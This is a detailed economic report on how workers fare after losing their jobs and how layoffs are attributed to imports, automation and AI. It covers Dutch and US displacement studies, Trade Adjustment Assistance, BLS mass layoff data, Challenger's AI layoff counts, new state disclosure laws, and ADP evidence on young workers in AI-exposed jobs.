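Sarah Bana found that displaced workers did worse when demand for their old occupation was falling. Economists have had trouble measuring the cost of switching occupations because people choose whether to switch, and those with the worst prospects may have the least choice. Bana avoided this problem by looking at demand for a worker's old occupation, which the worker doesn't control.

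### Workers at firms that automate

*What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) uses Dutch records that link individual workers to their employers' spending on automation. The spending data come from a survey of what firms pay outside specialists for automation services, which can include warehouse systems and self-service checkouts as well as factory equipment. The paper identifies years in which a firm's automation spending, as a share of its costs, was at least three times the usual level. Of 35,567 firms, 10,422 had such a year between 2000 and 2016.

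The study followed people who had worked for at least three years at firms that automated. It compared them with workers on similar pay in the same sector, whose firms had a burst of automation spending at a different time. This is fairer than a comparison with workers at firms that never automated, because those firms already tended to be developing differently.

In the 2020 draft of Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025), the average worker at an automating firm lost a total of 10 percent of one year's earnings, or about €4,000, over five years. The published version puts the loss at 9 percent. In the draft, the yearly loss grew from 1 percent at first to 3 percent in the fifth year. Extra unemployment and other benefits replaced only about 15 percent of the lost earnings. Older workers and those at small firms lost more, while people hired less than three years before the automation had no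 measurable loss.

These losses can't be compared directly with the much larger ones in Pennsylvania. The Pennsylvania figure covers only people who left their employers, while the Dutch figure averages over everyone who worked at the firm, including the majority who stayed. If automation pushed out 10 workers in 100, and each of them lost 25 percent of their pay while the other 90 lost nothing, the average loss would be 2.5 percent.

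Bessen and colleagues found no clear fall in daily wages among people who were working, and concluded that the losses came from time without work. Averaging weakens this conclusion somewhat, because a pay cut for a small group of workers who left their jobs would barely change the average. Still, automation seems to have displaced workers a few at a time, which is probably easier on a local labor market than a mass layoff.

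A firm-wide average can also hide gains for some workers. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) studied robots in the Netherlands from 2009 to 2020 and found lower earnings and employment for blue-collar workers whose tasks were routine or replaceable, while other workers benefited. About half of these effects came from differences between the workers, because firms that bought robots had been hiring people with higher earnings potential, especially for jobs the robots did not directly affect.

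### Places recovered, but the original workers often did not

Areas that lost factory jobs to Chinese imports eventually gained more jobs than they had lost, but other people held most of the new ones. In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) followed both commuting zones and individual workers in 43 states from 2000 to 2019. They measured each zone's exposure to the growth in Chinese imports between 2000 and 2007 much as Autor, Dorn and Hanson had in their earlier study.

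The table shows the effect of one standard deviation more exposure, compared with other zones. The first three rows are percentages of the zone's working-age population in 2000, and the last is in percentage points.

| | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of working-age people with jobs | −1.4 | −1.0 |

A zone could gain jobs and still have a smaller share of its people working if its population grew faster than its number of jobs. Suppose a zone has 100,000 working-age people and 75,000 jobs. If it adds 2,100 jobs and 5,000 people, the share with jobs falls from 75 to 73.4 percent. The 2019 estimate for this share is uncertain enough that the effect could be zero, so the safest conclusion is that the extra jobs did not raise the share.

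Women accounted for nearly three-quarters of the net job gain, and college graduates for more than nine-tenths. By race and ethnicity, the whole gain went to Hispanic workers and a group made up mainly of Asian workers. Many of them were immigrants or had been children in 2000. White and Black employment did not grow. Black workers held only 9 percent of factory jobs in 2000, but Black workers without degrees accounted for nearly as much of the net job loss as white workers without degrees.

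More than half of the new jobs were in health care and education, and many others were in shops and restaurants. All of the net growth was in industries that pay less than average for comparable workers. Autor and colleagues suggest that Social Security and Medicare helped pay for this growth, because former factory workers grew old in these places and needed care.

The study also followed everyone who had a factory job in 2000. By 2010, one standard deviation more exposure had lowered the share with any job by about 1 percentage point. By 2019 that gap had mostly closed, but workers from the more exposed areas were 2.5 points more likely to be working outside manufacturing in the same area and 1.2 points less likely to still have a factory job there. High earners had nearly caught up with similar workers in less exposed places, but low earners were still less likely to have a job and much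 less likely to have moved up to a well-paid one.

These workers were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to be working in another commuting zone. This contradicts what economists had often assumed, that people would leave a place that lost its industry. Falling house prices may have kept some people where they were.

Much of the decline in factory employment came from young people who never started factory work, especially US-born white men without degrees. German factories adjusted to robots in a similar way.

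### Finding work today

In January 2026, 66 percent of people who had lost a long-held job in the previous three years were working again, 18 percent were looking for work, and 16 percent had left the labor force, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026). These figures cover 3.3 million people who had been with their employers for at least three years, including 642,000 who lost manufacturing jobs.

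The reemployment rate depends heavily on the state of the economy. In Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys, it rose from 56 percent in January 2012, after the Great Recession, to 66 percent in 2016 and 70 percent in January 2020, just before the pandemic.

Age also makes a large difference. In 2026 the rate was 73 percent for people aged 25 to 54 and 57 percent for those aged 55 to 64. The study of Pennsylvania workers, by contrast, found that those born in the 1930s lost no larger a share of their earnings than those born in the 1950s. But it left out people born before 1930 and anyone who stopped working altogether, so it missed much of the harm to older workers.

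The reemployment rate was 67 percent for white workers, 64 percent for Hispanic workers and 61 percent for Black workers. It was 65 percent both for managers and professionals and for production and transportation workers, which is a reason to doubt that office workers find new jobs much more easily than factory workers, at least in the current labor market.

Among people who had lost one full-time job and found another, 49 percent were earning at least as much as before, down from 62 percent two years earlier. Like the simple before-and-after comparison in Pennsylvania, this measure leaves out the raises they would have received if they had kept their old jobs, so fewer than half had fully recovered.

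### Retraining and wage insurance

Short training courses have done little for displaced workers. In a New Jersey experiment in the 1980s, officials required randomly chosen people on unemployment benefits to attend a two-week workshop on finding work, then referred some of them, also at random, to retraining. The workshop raised earnings by $450 over a year and cost a few hundred dollars a person. Referral to retraining added no significant gain, although the training cost at least $2,300.

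Jacobson and colleagues calculated what it would take for training to replace the $6,000 a year that a typical worker in their study had lost. Even if training earned a return of 12 percent a year, which is high for education, it would cost

$6,000 / 0.12 = $50,000 per worker.

That would pay for about two years of full-time study, including lost wages. Most programs lasted a few months and cost a few thousand dollars, so their poor results are weak evidence about whether longer training would work.

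Some evidence suggests that federal trade assistance can help workers who lose their jobs. The economist Benjamin Hyman compared applicants whose cases happened to go to stricter or more lenient investigators. Approved applicants could get long-term training and extended benefits, and they earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years. The yearly gain had faded by the end of the decade, so the program sped up their recovery but did not permanently raise their pay.

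Unemployment insurance stops when a person takes a job, but most of the lost earnings come afterwards. Among the Pennsylvania workers who drew benefits for 26 weeks or more, the typical benefit was 45 percent of their old pay but 78 percent of their new pay. For more than a third of them, benefits paid more than the new job did. Extending the benefits would help these workers but could delay their return to work.

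Jacobson and colleagues therefore proposed a subsidy, now usually called wage insurance, that replaces part of the difference between old and new pay. If a worker's pay falls from $30,000 to $20,000 a year and the program covers half of the difference, it pays $5,000 a year. Only people who take a new job receive the subsidy, and those whose pay fell the most receive the most.

The federal government later offered wage insurance to some workers aged fifty and over who had lost jobs to trade. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people just above and below that age. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, mainly because they spent less time without a job. The result is encouraging, but it comes from people around fifty in one program. The subsidy was also temporary, so a steelworker who lost 40 percent of his pay would still have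 lost a good deal.

### Does the cause of the job loss matter?

*Training, technological changes, and displacement* found that older American workers who lost jobs to technological change in the 1990s had a larger drop in earnings than other displaced workers. It attributes the difference mostly to seniority. These workers' pay had risen steeply over many years with one employer, so they had more to lose.

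In their Pennsylvania study, Jacobson and colleagues found that displaced metalworkers lost 40 percent of their earnings and displaced finance workers lost 3.5 percent, compared with all workers who kept their jobs. But when they compared each group only with people who kept jobs in the same industry, losing a long-held job reduced earnings by about 25 percent in both industries. The first comparison showed a large gap because metalworkers who kept their jobs were also losing earnings, while pay in finance was rising quickly.

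Local conditions also mattered. Similar workers lost 34 percent of their earnings if their jobs disappeared in Pittsburgh in 1982, and 19 percent if it happened in Philadelphia in 1985. An import surge, a competitor's new technology or a recession can put thousands of people with the same skills out of work in the same town. The cause therefore matters mostly through its effects on the occupation and the area. These studies can't rule out a further effect of the cause itself, because they don't compare otherwise identical workers who lost the same job for different reasons.

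Time in the job, age, demand for the worker's occupation and the number of other people nearby looking for work are usually more useful for deciding how to help displaced workers than the cause of the layoff. An employment office can find out most of this on the day of a layoff, while economists still disagree about why the mills closed. A program limited to people who lost jobs to trade, or to AI, has to determine the cause at each plant and will turn away other workers with the same losses.

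Knowing what caused job losses matters much more when a government is deciding whether to slow imports or automation, or who should pay for the harm. Jacobson and colleagues give the example of freer trade, which benefits most people but harms a few, so compensating those few may be both fair and politically necessary. The same argument could apply to AI if its effect on jobs were clear.

Knowing which jobs AI could affect would not be enough to decide who needs help. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) separate workers' exposure to AI from their ability to cope with losing a job. They find that some highly exposed workers are relatively well placed to adjust, while others have few means to do so.

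## Official and employer statements of why jobs were cut

For sixty years, American officials had to decide whether particular workers had lost their jobs because of imports, since only those workers could get Trade Adjustment Assistance. Until 2013, the Bureau of Labor Statistics also asked employers why they had made large layoffs. The best-known figures on AI layoffs come from a private firm that counts what employers announce. The people who gave the reasons in these records often stood to gain or lose by naming imports, machines or AI.

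### Proving that imports cost a job

President Kennedy launched Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962, alongside a bill to cut tariffs. At first the Tariff Commission investigated workers' petitions. To approve one, it had to find that imports had risen mainly because of a tariff concession, and that these imports were the major factor in the layoffs. It approved none until 1969.

In the Trade Act of 1974, Congress dropped the link to tariff concessions and moved the investigations to the Department of Labor. Imports now needed only to have "contributed importantly" to the layoffs, meaning they were an important cause but not necessarily the most important one. Investigators asked the company about its sales and asked its customers whether they had switched to imports. Congress later extended the program to workers whose employers had moved production abroad, starting in the 1990s with moves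 to Mexico and Canada.

Federal agencies could reach different decisions about the harm from imports because their legal tests differed. In 1980 the autoworkers' union and Ford asked the International Trade Commission for limits on imported cars. The law allowed limits only if imports mattered at least as much as any other cause of the industry's troubles. The commission voted three to two against limits, largely because the recession had hurt sales more. Around the same time, the Department of Labor approved benefits for hundreds of thousands of laid-off autoworkers under a looser test. Both decisions fit the sales figures for 1978 to 1982, when imports accounted for a fifth to a third of the fall in domestic car sales.

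An approval covered a whole group of workers at a plant. In the hypothetical plant with 1,000 workers, imports and machines together eliminated 550 jobs, and machines alone would have eliminated 300 of those. The department could still have approved all 550 workers, so the program's totals can't show how job losses divide between trade and automation.

Some investigators were also stricter than others, so similar layoffs could end up with different official causes. Hyman's study of the program's benefits was possible only because of these differences in strictness.

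*U.S. layoffs are up for four consecutive years* (Gresser, 2026) lists what workers approved for trade assistance could receive by 2015: two years of training, temporary wage insurance for older workers, tax credits for health insurance and help with moving costs. Workers whose plants had automated without losing sales to imports were eligible for none of this, but they could claim ordinary unemployment insurance and apply to general training programs. Congress created one such program in 1962, under the Manpower Development and Training Act, largely because of worries about automation. Neither it nor its successors required proof of why someone was out of work, but they usually offered less than trade assistance did.

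Laid-off workers and their unions therefore had good reason to blame imports rather than machines. This probably influenced how people described plant closures, though the program's records can't show by how much.

Trade assistance reached few people. Gresser reports that about 85,700 workers a year received it between 2014 and 2018, or roughly 0.4 percent of everyone laid off. Most laid-off workers had worked in places such as shops, hospitals and government offices, where imports were very unlikely to have caused the layoffs. Gresser argues that the program required people in distress to find statistics and economic analysis to prove their case. He and his colleague Taylor Maag proposed opening it to all displaced workers, and expected it to serve about a million people a year at a cost of $6 billion.

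The program lapsed in 2022. Gresser gives an example of job losses it would miss today: Goodyear plans to close its tire plant in Fayetteville, North Carolina, by the end of 2027, eliminating about 1,700 jobs. Goodyear told the press about short-term costs and weaker demand for tires, and on calls with investors it mentioned a $420 million loss from inflation, tariffs and other costs. Gresser thinks American tariffs probably hurt the plant more than competing imports did. If so, its workers might have failed the import test even though trade policy contributed to the closure.

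### Asking employers for a reason

The Mass Layoff Statistics covered large layoffs whatever their cause. Congress had little accurate information on mass layoffs and plant closings, and it wanted better data after the recession of 1981 and 1982.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Mass Layoff Statistics Program* describes how state agencies searched unemployment insurance records for private employers with at least 50 new claims in five weeks. Thirty days later, an official contacted each employer. If at least 50 people had been laid off for more than 30 days, the official asked how many had lost their jobs, whether the employer expected to call them back, and why it had laid them off.

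The official then recorded the answer under one of a fixed set of reasons. In 2004 there were nineteen, including automation, import competition, reorganization and "slack work" (a lack of orders). In 2007 the bureau added four reasons (domestic competition, excess inventory, a hazardous workplace and cost cutting) and sorted all the reasons into seven groups. *Improvements to Mass Layoff Economic Reasons* (2007) describes these changes and warns that figures from 2007 on are not strictly comparable with earlier ones.

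The revision had mixed effects on the study of automation. Managers of a steel mill that had lost its customers to a minimill could now give domestic competition as the reason for job cuts, but managers of a company that had bought machines to save money could now give cost cutting as the reason instead of automation.

The figures below are numbers of workers separated from their jobs. They come from two BLS tables titled *Table 2. Reason for layoff*, one for early 2004 and one for 2011 and 2012.

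| Reason | January–March 2004 | April–June 2011 | January–March 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | withheld | 513 | 626 |
| Import competition | 1,182 | withheld | 0 |
| Slack work | 16,999 | 21,063 | 17,725 |
| Reorganization | 26,982 | 7,746 | 11,233 |
| No reason obtained | 15,656 | 48,913 | 39,174 |
| All reasons, including others | 239,361 | 317,546 | 245,901 |

Employers attributed 0.16 percent of the separations to automation in the spring of 2011 and 0.25 percent in early 2012. The bureau withheld the 2004 figure under its disclosure rules, but it was less than 0.8 percent, because subtracting the published counts for other reasons from the total leaves 1,856 separations for automation and three other withheld reasons combined.

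In the spring of 2011, employers who refused to give a reason for layoffs or didn't know it laid off 95 times as many people as those who named automation. If automation caused just 2 percent of these unexplained separations, including them would nearly triple the automation count.

Employers rarely named imports either. In early 2004, they blamed import competition for separations at a rate of about 4,700 a year. Autor, Dorn and Hanson's estimate for Chinese imports alone works out to about 140,000 factory jobs lost a year between 2000 and 2007. Their estimate also includes small layoffs and people factories would otherwise have hired, so the two numbers should not match. But a thirtyfold gap suggests that many employers who lost business to imports gave some other reason for layoffs.

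### Why the survey missed both causes

Before 2004, the bureau listed moving work abroad or elsewhere in the United States as one of the reasons for a layoff. It then took relocation off the list and asked about it separately for all layoffs except those that were seasonal or for a vacation period. Officials asked whether the company had moved work to another of its own locations and whether it had contracted work out to another company. If either answer was yes, they asked whether the work had stayed in the country and how many layoffs the move had caused.

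In the first quarter of 2004, 16,021 of the 239,361 separations (6.7 percent) were in layoffs that involved moved work. Leaving out seasonal and vacation layoffs raises the share to 8.8 percent. Employers gave reorganization as the reason for more than half of the 16,021 separations, and import competition for only 219. Without the separate questions, most of these moves would not have shown up in the statistics.

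Much of the work that employers moved stayed in the United States. According to Levine's 2008 report for Congress, *Unemployment Through Layoffs and Offshore Outsourcing*, layoffs in which employers moved work accounted for about 10 percent of separations in 2006, excluding seasonal and vacation layoffs. Confirmed moves abroad accounted for about 2 percent. But employers gave complete information on only 227 of 334 moves. If the remaining moves went abroad at the same rate, the offshore share of separations would be about 4 percent.

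The bureau never added a similar question about machines. If a company reorganized a plant around new equipment and gave reorganization as the reason for layoffs, nobody asked whether the equipment had taken over any work. The bureau therefore probably undercounted job losses from automation by more than those from offshoring.

The survey had other gaps that affected its counts for both automation and offshoring. Levine points out that it left out small firms and layoffs of fewer than 50 people, and that it probably missed many office jobs that moved abroad. In the Dutch study of firms that automated, workers seemed to leave a few at a time, which would rarely have produced 50 unemployment claims in five weeks. A company that automated by not replacing people who retired would not have appeared in the survey.

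Employers also tended to know only the most immediate cause, so a company that had lost customers to a more automated rival or to imports would probably have given "slack work" as the reason. A local manager might not have known why headquarters had chosen that plant for job cuts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledged that some employers could not or would not give correct information.

The bureau ended the program in 2013, after automatic cuts to the federal budget. It still surveys households about unemployment and employers about hiring and layoffs, but Levine notes that neither survey asks why employers laid people off. The government therefore had no comparable data when companies began to blame AI for layoffs.

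### How Challenger counts AI job cuts

Employers pay Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago outplacement firm, to help laid-off workers find new jobs. Each month the firm adds up the job cuts that American employers have announced, using company statements, news reports and layoff notices, and records the reasons employers give.

*Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives the totals through November. The AI figures come from *AI job cuts near 21,000* (2026), an article in Human Resources Director.

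| January–November | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts citing AI | 54,694 | 142,393 | +160% |
| All other cuts | 1,116,127 | 550,117 | −51% |
| All announced cuts | 1,170,821 | 692,510 | −41% |
| Share citing AI | 5% | 21% | |

The AI share more than quadrupled, partly because the number of other cuts fell by half. More than half of the fall in total cuts came from government, where announcements dropped 92 percent, from nearly 300,000 to 23,794. Excluding government, the AI share still rose from about 6 percent to 21 percent, so employers did name AI more often. But they might now be attributing to AI some cuts that they would have called restructuring in 2024, and the count can't show how many.

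Monthly figures are even harder to interpret. Employers cited AI for 1,265 cuts in October 2026 and 20,992 in November, or 3 percent and 28 percent of the totals. A few large announcements can dominate a month's count, so this sixteenfold rise does not show a similar rise in the number of people AI could replace. November's total included a Procter & Gamble plan that runs until 2030. Insurers also announced 5,711 cuts that month, their most on record, and Allstate named AI as a factor in its cuts.

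Levine's 2008 criticisms of layoff announcements also apply here. A company may not carry out its plan, or may spread it over several years. Some of the people affected take early retirement or transfer to other jobs. The press is most likely to report on the largest employers, and may not mention that a company cutting jobs is also hiring.

Job cuts are also hard to classify by cause when a company gives several reasons. Allstate called AI a factor, and Procter & Gamble named it among others. *Human Resources Director* adds the November cuts attributed to AI to the 25,107 attributed to market and economic conditions, and this total is correct only if no cut is in both groups. In that case, a cut with several causes is counted entirely under one of them, as it was in Trade Adjustment Assistance.

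The AI count is also small compared with all layoffs. The cuts that employers blamed on AI in the first eleven months of 2026 equal less than 1 percent of the 21.2 million layoffs that Gresser cites for 2025. That total, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, includes firings and the end of seasonal jobs. AI could still have eliminated more jobs than the count suggests, since small employers rarely announce cuts and the count leaves out people whom companies decided not to hire.

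### No AI layoffs in New York's notices

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act and state laws require larger employers to give advance notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. In 2025 New York became the first state to add a question about AI to its WARN notices. An employer that cites technological innovation or automation as a reason for the job cuts is supposed to name the technology, such as AI or robots.

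*These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that in the first year, no employer named AI as a reason for layoffs. Giella writes that either AI was not driving layoffs or employers were not reporting the reason accurately.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. New York employers file hundreds of notices a year. If 1 percent of all notices should have named AI, the probability of finding none in 500 would be

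0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7 percent.

But AI layoffs may really have been rare in New York that year. In an August 2025 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, only 1 percent of service firms in the region said they had laid anyone off because of AI in the previous six months. Companies had less reason to mislead a confidential survey than to mislead investors or a state agency. Employers may also have used AI to avoid hiring, as Raymond and Dillon found with GitHub Copilot, and they don't have to file a notice for that.

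The question was also unclear. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, said that without guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". New York's zero is therefore weak evidence that AI eliminated no jobs, but it gives good reason to doubt that employers will volunteer on a government form that AI led to job cuts.

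### What the new laws require

California's SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, requires much more detail. Employers there already had to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, but according to a California Assembly analysis, they did not have to say when AI or automation was responsible.

GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) reproduces the final text. It applies when "an AI system or other automated technology" causes a layoff, relocation or closure "in whole or in substantial part" by replacing or automating jobs. The employer must then report

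- how many layoffs are substantially due to the technology, in which occupations and where
- which job functions the technology will take over
- what type of AI system or other technology it is

The notice must also be labeled at the top as being for a technology displacement. The state's Employment Development Department must publish a summary of the notices and a statewide summary every quarter.

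Giella writes that the law takes effect in July 2027, but the law's text doesn't set a start date. California laws without one normally take effect the following January 1, in this case in 2027. The July date may come from SB 947, another law Newsom signed that day, which limits automated firing decisions. SB 947 takes effect on July 1, 2027, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026).

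According to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), an earlier draft of the bill would have required employers to notify the state when they stopped hiring for a job solely because of AI or other automation. Lawmakers dropped that requirement and instead asked the department for a single report on AI and hiring by January 2028.

Without it, the law will miss the kind of loss that Raymond and Dillon found. It will also miss gradual layoffs, because it defines a mass layoff as one that affects at least 50 people within 30 days at a site that employs 75 or more. A company could lay off 40 people a month for a year without having to give notice of a mass layoff.

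Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, in force since October 2026, requires employers to disclose in their WARN notices whether job cuts are connected to AI or other technological change, according to Giella. New York's legislature has passed a broader bill, the AI Labor Information Act, which would require publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on jobs and working hours lost or added because of AI, and on positions left unfilled. The bill was still awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's signature on August 27, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

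Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025, and members of the House introduced a version in June 2026. Under the bill, according to Giella, the Department of Labor would collect reports of AI-related layoffs from companies and federal agencies and publish the results.

| Law or bill | Technology covered | Does it cover jobs left unfilled? |
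|---|---|---|
| New York WARN question | AI and other automation | No |
| California SB 951 | AI "or other automated technology" | Only in one report, due by 2028 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | AI and other technological change | Not in layoff notices |
| New York AI Labor Information Act (unsigned in August 2026) | AI | Yes |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (proposed) | AI | Sponsors say it covers changes in hiring |

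### Can the laws tell AI from other automation?

SB 951 defines AI as a machine-based system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". A language model meets this definition, and so does a robot arm trained on images to find parts in a bin. An arm that repeats the same weld all day infers nothing, so it would count as other automated technology.

The law doesn't define "other automated technology", which could include a self-checkout machine, new payroll software or even the transfer machines at Ford's Cleveland engine plant. Job cuts caused by any of these would require the same statement at the top of the notice, and the law doesn't require the department to count AI separately in its quarterly summaries. Thousands of reported "technology displacements" in California might therefore include few caused by AI. Separating AI from other automation will require reading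 employers' descriptions of the technology, which could be as vague as "AI-enabled automation".

Under a law that covers only AI, the employer must decide whether its new warehouse robots count as AI, and if it decides they don't, the job losses go unrecorded. There would also be no figures for ordinary automation to compare with the AI figures. California's broader wording at least puts both kinds of notice in the same place.

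None of the definitions specifies how large a part AI must play. SB 951 doesn't explain "substantial part", so a company that cuts 300 jobs because of falling sales and a new chatbot will have to decide for itself whether the chatbot's part was substantial. The wording allows AI to be one of several important causes, as the old trade test did for trade, but no official will investigate each case as happened under the trade program. While the bill was still in draft, Porzio, Posey and Guzman (2026) warned in *Using Past Tech Transitions as a Lens for Calif. Worker AI Bill* that such a law could be difficult to administer.

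The new law may also cover a company when other firms' AI replaces its products or services, but only if the company automates too. A translation agency that closes because its customers now use a language model has not automated any of its own jobs, so its owner could truthfully report a lack of work.

### Reasons to exaggerate the role of AI

Executives who announce job cuts are often speaking to investors. Attributing the cuts to AI suggests that the company is becoming more efficient, while attributing them to weak sales suggests that it is in trouble. This gives executives a motive for AI washing, which means blaming AI for cuts they made for other reasons.

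Companies have exaggerated what their AI could do. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission settled a case against Presto Automation over its AI system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for human order takers, but most orders needed help from people, many of them in other countries. A restaurant that dismissed its order takers after buying the system could have attributed the job cuts to AI, even though some of the work had moved abroad.

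In February 2024, while preparing to go public, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive said that the focus on costs had lowered quality and that Klarna would recruit human agents again. The assistant was handling a large share of customers' questions, so the original claim had some basis, but Klarna had announced the savings before it knew how many people it would still need.

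Amazon's explanation for the 14,000 office job cuts it announced in October 2025 changed within days. In June, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told employees that AI would shrink the company's office workforce over the next few years. When Amazon announced the cuts, it told staff that AI was the most transformative technology since the internet. Two days later, Jassy told investors that the cuts were not really about AI, at least not yet, and that the company had too many layers of management. Someone recording the stated reason could have chosen AI or restructuring, depending on which statement they used.

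Some companies may plausibly cite AI to hide weak demand, but there is much less evidence for this than for exaggeration of AI's role in general. Proving it would require evidence of what managers were thinking when they decided on the cuts. Many employers still admit to poor conditions. Market and economic conditions were the most common stated reason for job cuts in November 2026, for the third month in a row.

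### Reasons to play it down

Blaming AI for job cuts can also anger workers and customers. In April 2025 the language-learning company Duolingo said it would become "AI-first" and gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do. Many users protested, and some said they would delete the app. Within weeks its chief executive wrote that he did not see AI replacing the company's employees. That may have been accurate, since the plan concerned contractors, but the protests gave other executives a reason to be careful about blaming AI.

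The New York Times reported in October 2025 on internal Amazon documents about using robots to avoid hiring hundreds of thousands of warehouse workers. They included suggestions to avoid the words "automation" and "AI" in public and to use terms such as "advanced technology" instead. Amazon said the documents were incomplete and did not reflect its overall hiring plans. They are still direct evidence that people at Amazon had considered how to make automation less noticeable, which could not be detected by counting the reasons employers give for job cuts.

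Legal risk is another motive. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 951 because of compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The penalties are modest, since an employer that fails to give the required notice can be fined up to $500 a day, or $30,000 over 60 days. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* confirms that the new law leaves them unchanged. A large company might worry more about being named on a public list. It could also fear that a written admission would help a union or a dismissed worker in a later dispute.

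These motives can affect the same company, which might tell investors that AI will let it operate with fewer people, then file a notice in New York that doesn't mention AI. Both statements could be true if the New York layoffs come from a closed office and the AI savings come from jobs elsewhere that the company doesn't refill. The difference between Challenger's 142,393 and New York's zero therefore doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth, especially since the two cover different periods and New York is one state.

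A stated reason is easier to check when it is specific. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports advice from Challenger and the labor-data company Lightcast that a plan for AI job cuts must name the work that AI changes. If an insurer says software now reads the claims forms 200 clerks used to read, those clerks can say whether that is true, and a reporter can check whether the company is advertising for more clerks. SB 951 will require this kind of detail, so its notices could be more useful than a checkbox if employers fill them in honestly.

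## Testing employment data for an effect of AI

Payroll records and household surveys can show which jobs are disappearing even when employers give no reason, or a misleading one, for cutting them. Economists who use this data to study AI usually compare workers whose tasks a language model can do with workers whose tasks it can't, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They have found no large loss of jobs across the American economy. Several studies find that young people are having more trouble getting office jobs, but it is unclear how much of that is due to AI.

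### Scoring occupations

Most of these studies start with an exposure score for each occupation. Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors published a widely used set in the journal Science in 2024, based on a Labor Department database of the tasks in each occupation. Human raters and the language model GPT-4 judged whether a model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering quality. A task counts in full if the model could do this by itself, and half if it would need additional software:

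exposure = share of tasks (model alone) + ½ × share of tasks (model with other software).

Suppose a claims clerk has 20 equally important tasks. If a model alone could speed up 8 of them and would need other software for 6 more, the score is 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55.

A high score means AI could change much of the work, not that the job will disappear, since lower costs can also bring in more customers. The AI company Anthropic publishes a measure closer to actual use. It sorts conversations with its model Claude by occupational task and by whether the user hands the task over or works through it with Claude.

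### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known study of this kind uses records from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers from January 2021 to June 2026. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Compared with where it would be if it had kept pace, employment in the exposed occupations has a shortfall of

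1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19 percent.

The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable shortfall, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed occupations grew about 10 percent. Across all ages, employment grew 4 percent in the most exposed fifth and 6 percent in the whole sample.

The 19 percent is a difference between two groups, so it doesn't mean that AI eliminated 19 percent of these jobs. Suppose 200 young people work, half of them in exposed occupations, and 10 of the exposed workers become electricians. The exposed group now has 90 workers and the other group has 110, an 18 percent shortfall, although everyone still has a job. In the ADP data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell only 1.9 percent, but employment in every older age group grew.

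The gap comes from hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them, and Raymond and Dillon found the same for programmers at firms that bought GitHub Copilot. Layoffs may matter more in some places. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) tracks AI-related job loss through unemployment claims. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe its results as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated Californians in exposed jobs.

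The strongest evidence that AI is involved comes from the Claude conversations. Employment of young workers fell about 10 percent for each standard deviation increase in how often users handed an occupation's tasks over to Claude, but had no clear relationship with how often users worked through the tasks with Claude. A general slump in office work would not obviously produce this difference. But the tasks people hand over may also be the easiest to automate with ordinary software or send abroad.

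### Comparing workers at the same firm

A firm that expects a recession might stop hiring in every occupation. If it employs many young people in exposed jobs, its hiring freeze would look like an effect of AI in a comparison of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also compared occupations within the same firm. If a firm's young staff fall from 100 to 80 in exposed jobs and from 100 to 90 in other jobs, the within-firm shortfall is 11 percent (1 − 80/90). This calculation removes the 10 percent decline common to both groups.

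By this method, employment of young workers fell about 7 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 11 percent in the next fifth, relative to the least exposed. The estimate for the most exposed fifth varies with the data and the firms included. The original 2025 version of the study found an 11 percent fall for that group, using only firms that regularly hired young workers. With the same restriction, the current data show a fall of about 5 percent, which could easily be due to chance.

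The within-firm comparison can also remove part of AI's real effect. If a call center loses its clients to a competitor that uses AI, it may cut jobs in every occupation at once. A similar study of steel would have missed the job losses at integrated mills that lost their customers to minimills.

### Do national surveys show the same gap?

The firms in the study are larger than average, and ADP's clients are not a random sample of American employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth in the ADP data. In the government survey, the relative fall was only 2 points, with a margin of error from a 5.5-point fall to a 1-point gain.

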